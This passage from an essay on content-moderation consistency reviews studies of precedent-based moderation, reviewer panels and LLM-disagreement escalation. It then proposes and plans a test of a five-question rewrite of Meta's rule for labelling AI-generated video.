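Courts also limit disagreement by following earlier decisions in similar cases. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a simple version of this on comments from three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people. For each new comment, software found 15 similar past cases. A participant marked the ones that applied, and the software used those to determine the new decision. Other participants judged comments using only written guidelines.

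In four of the five groups, people who used precedents matched the group's actual decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often. Language models that followed the same process improved by 21 to 33 points in those groups. Neither people nor models improved significantly in the fifth group, the subreddit AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate more ambiguous content than those of the other groups.

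The gains depended on making the precedents binding. After reading the past cases, participants also made their own final decisions, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines alone. Reviewers may therefore gain little from reading examples if they can still decide as they like. The human experiment had only 95 participants across the five groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from examples.

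Chen and Zhang measured accuracy rather than agreement between reviewers, and two reviewers could choose different precedents for the same comment and reach opposite results. Because the precedents came from the same body of decisions as the correct answers, they also showed habits that the written guidelines left out. This helps if a platform wants reviewers to continue its past practice, but not if that practice was wrong.

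*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system, built for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote), in which software rather than reviewers chooses the precedents. A model first turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the post's most suspicious phrases. Software then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each case counts as a vote for its own label, but only if the new post is similar enough to pass a threshold set for that case. If the post passes none of the thresholds, it goes to a person.

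When the policy changes, staff relabel cases in the library instead of retraining the model. The researchers tested this with 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which received a different label after a policy change. In the best results, 86.8 per cent of the posts that the system gave a particular label deserved it, and the system found 90.1 per cent of all the posts that deserved that label. The system was expensive to build, since the summarising model alone needed 100,000 annotated posts.

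Voting should treat close copies alike, because their summaries will normally retrieve the same past cases. But it would also repeat old mistakes. Meta left several copies of the Haifa video unlabelled, and if those decisions had been in the library, each would have counted as a vote to leave the next copy unlabelled. The Oversight Board's rulings could correct some of those entries, but they would make a poor library by themselves because they include no precedent for leaving a realistic fake unlabelled.

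### Discussion and escalation

Majority voting can reduce disagreement even without discussion. If 70 per cent of reviewers would label a post, two individual reviewers disagree 42 per cent of the time, two panels of three disagree 34 per cent of the time, and two panels of nine disagree 18 per cent of the time. But nine reviewers cost nine times as much as one, and even large panels disagree half the time if opinion is evenly split.

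Discussion might achieve more, since reviewers can correct one another's factual mistakes. The Bluesky study offers a little evidence for this. Its two researchers initially disagreed about 31 of the 1,000 random posts. They settled 21 by discussion and passed the other ten to a third researcher. They also used the discussion to improve their written guidelines, which then applied to the remaining posts.

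Those 31 disagreements outnumbered the roughly 27 posts that the researchers ultimately judged violations, although some of the disagreements may have been about which label to use. Two people settled 21 cases, but one may simply have given in, so another pair might have decided differently. A better experiment would have several groups discuss the same posts separately and compare their decisions.

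AI models can discuss cases too, but research reviewed by Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, found that groups of models sometimes agreed too early or converged on shared misconceptions. In their own experiment, they ran one model separately with five prompts, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each version decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. They used disagreement between the versions as a warning.

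Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in comments on which the versions gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They thought these cases might involve a conflict of values that more information would not resolve. On 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, their measure correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators. A simpler measure, the split in the votes, correlated at 0.34, so comparing the reasons helped somewhat.

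The method had an F1 score of 0.59 at finding the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. If it missed as many disputed comments as it wrongly selected, it would find about 148 of the 250 most disputed comments and send about 102 less disputed ones for review. It also needs five model responses for each comment, so running it on all of a platform's posts would be expensive.

The experiment did not test whether escalation led to better or more consistent decisions. People tend to disagree about the comments that are escalated, so sending each one to a single reviewer could just replace the model's uncertainty with that person's opinion. Escalation is more likely to help if a small team of specialists discusses each case and records the reason for its decision, to use when a similar post comes up.

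### An untested rewrite of Meta's rule

To decide whether a post needs a High Risk AI label, reviewers must judge in one step how likely it is to deceive people, how serious the deception would be and whether the subject is important to the public. A drafter could split that decision into five questions, as in the untested illustration below.

Reviewers would answer each question as of the video's posting date, imagining a viewer who watches it once on a phone without reading the comments. They would apply the label if they answered yes to the first four questions and no to the last. If they could not answer a question, they would pass the post to a specialist team.

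| Question | Haifa video | Councillor video |
|---|---|---|
| Is it realistic enough for the viewer to take it for a real recording? | Yes, although some commenters noticed that it was AI-generated | Disputed: the mouth did not match the words, but the Oversight Board considered the portrayal realistic |
| Is there evidence of fabrication that a second reviewer could check? | Yes, if a fact-check of very similar footage or the unrealistic birds count | Yes, the mismatch between mouth and sound |
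| Does the post present the recording as fact? | Yes, it said "Live now" and came from a supposed news page | Disputed: nothing marked it as a joke, but Meta read the post as satire |
| Does it concern a current public event? | Yes, a war | Disputed: immigration is a public issue, but there was no election or crisis |
| Would the viewer recognise it as satire? | No | Disputed: Meta thought the post was satirical, while most of the Board wanted a strong warning |

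The questions work well for the Haifa video. They would also have prevented Meta's objection that it was too late for a label, because reviewers would consider only the date of posting. The drafters would still have to say how closely a video must match a debunked one before the existing fact-check counts as evidence.

For the councillor's video, four of the five questions remain open, but the rewrite would at least show where reviewers disagreed. If they split mainly on the fourth question, the drafters could replace "current public event" with "current public issue" or add the conduct of elected officials. If they split on satire, a new definition might not help much, because they would be making different guesses about what viewers understand. Surveying viewers would answer that better, but it would be too slow for most posts.

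Dividing a rule into parts can also make final decisions less consistent. Suppose that, for a certain post, 95 per cent of reviewers would favour a label on each of the five questions, and that their answers are independent. Only 77 per cent would favour a label on all five, as the rule requires, so two reviewers would reach different final decisions 35 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent would have labelled the post under the original wording, two reviewers would have disagreed only 18 per cent of the time. In practice the questions about realism, presentation and satire overlap, which would reduce the loss of consistency, but a drafter should still remove any question that rarely changes the result.

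The rewrite also changes what the rule covers. It drops "particularly high" and "materially", so a realistic fake of a cheering crowd at a state visit could get a High Risk AI label even if the deception did little harm. The AI-generated video of the real attack on Evin Prison would also get one, because the questions are about whether the recording is fabricated, not whether the event happened. A news report debunking a fake would not get the label, because the third question excludes it. Meta should decide which of these results it wants before it measures whether reviewers agree.

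### How to test the rewrite

A platform could compare the original rule with the rewrite on about 250 posts. Two reviewers would judge each post under the original rule and two others under the rewrite, all without seeing one another's answers. This would take 1,000 reviews, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. If the rewrite raised agreement from 75 to 85 per cent, the test would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

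The sample should include matched posts that differ in one respect. For example, some reviewers could see a fabricated speech with a caption calling it a joke, while others see it without the caption. Another pair could show the same speech posted a week before an election and six months before. No reviewer should see both versions of a post, because comparing them would reveal what is being tested. If the caption changes answers about realism as well as satire, reviewers are not judging the two questions separately. The sample should also include ordinary posts, since the matched ones might be clearer than anything users upload.

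Every reviewer should receive the same file, caption, account details, metadata results and fact-checks. Otherwise the test would confuse disagreement about the rule with differences in what reviewers knew. Reviewers would need some practice, but the practice posts should not count towards the results. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark that divides moderation policies into small rules, also excludes the examples used to train its annotators from its agreement figures. The training does not force annotators to agree, and it lets them mark a case as underdetermined when the evidence is insufficient.

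*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which five people independently label each text under several criteria and can answer "uncertain". It leaves out the "uncertain" answers when comparing an individual's answers with automated labels. A platform testing its rule should count those answers. Otherwise, the rule could seem clear only because reviewers had declined to answer the hard cases.

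The platform should publish kappa, raw agreement and the share of reviewers giving each answer, both for each question and for the final decision. In a sample of war footage, for example, kappa could be misleadingly low for the fourth question because nearly every post would concern a current event. The drafters could also use the results for each question to see which wording to change.

AI moderators should judge the same posts separately. The platform could run each model several times with identical instructions, then with the rule reworded as Chakrabarti and colleagues reworded theirs, and then compare different models. These runs would distinguish random variation, sensitivity to wording, and differences between models. The platform should calculate kappa separately for humans and AI, because two copies of one model may agree with each other while both disagree with most people.

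To measure accuracy, two panels that had not taken part in the review could examine all the evidence and decide what outcome the original rule was meant to produce for each post. Meta's specialists and the Oversight Board disagreed about the councillor's video, so the panels should not both come from just one of those groups. The platform would treat the decisions on which the panels agreed as the correct answers and report the other posts as unresolved.

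The drafters should write the questions using one set of posts and test them on another, or the wording may suit only the first set.
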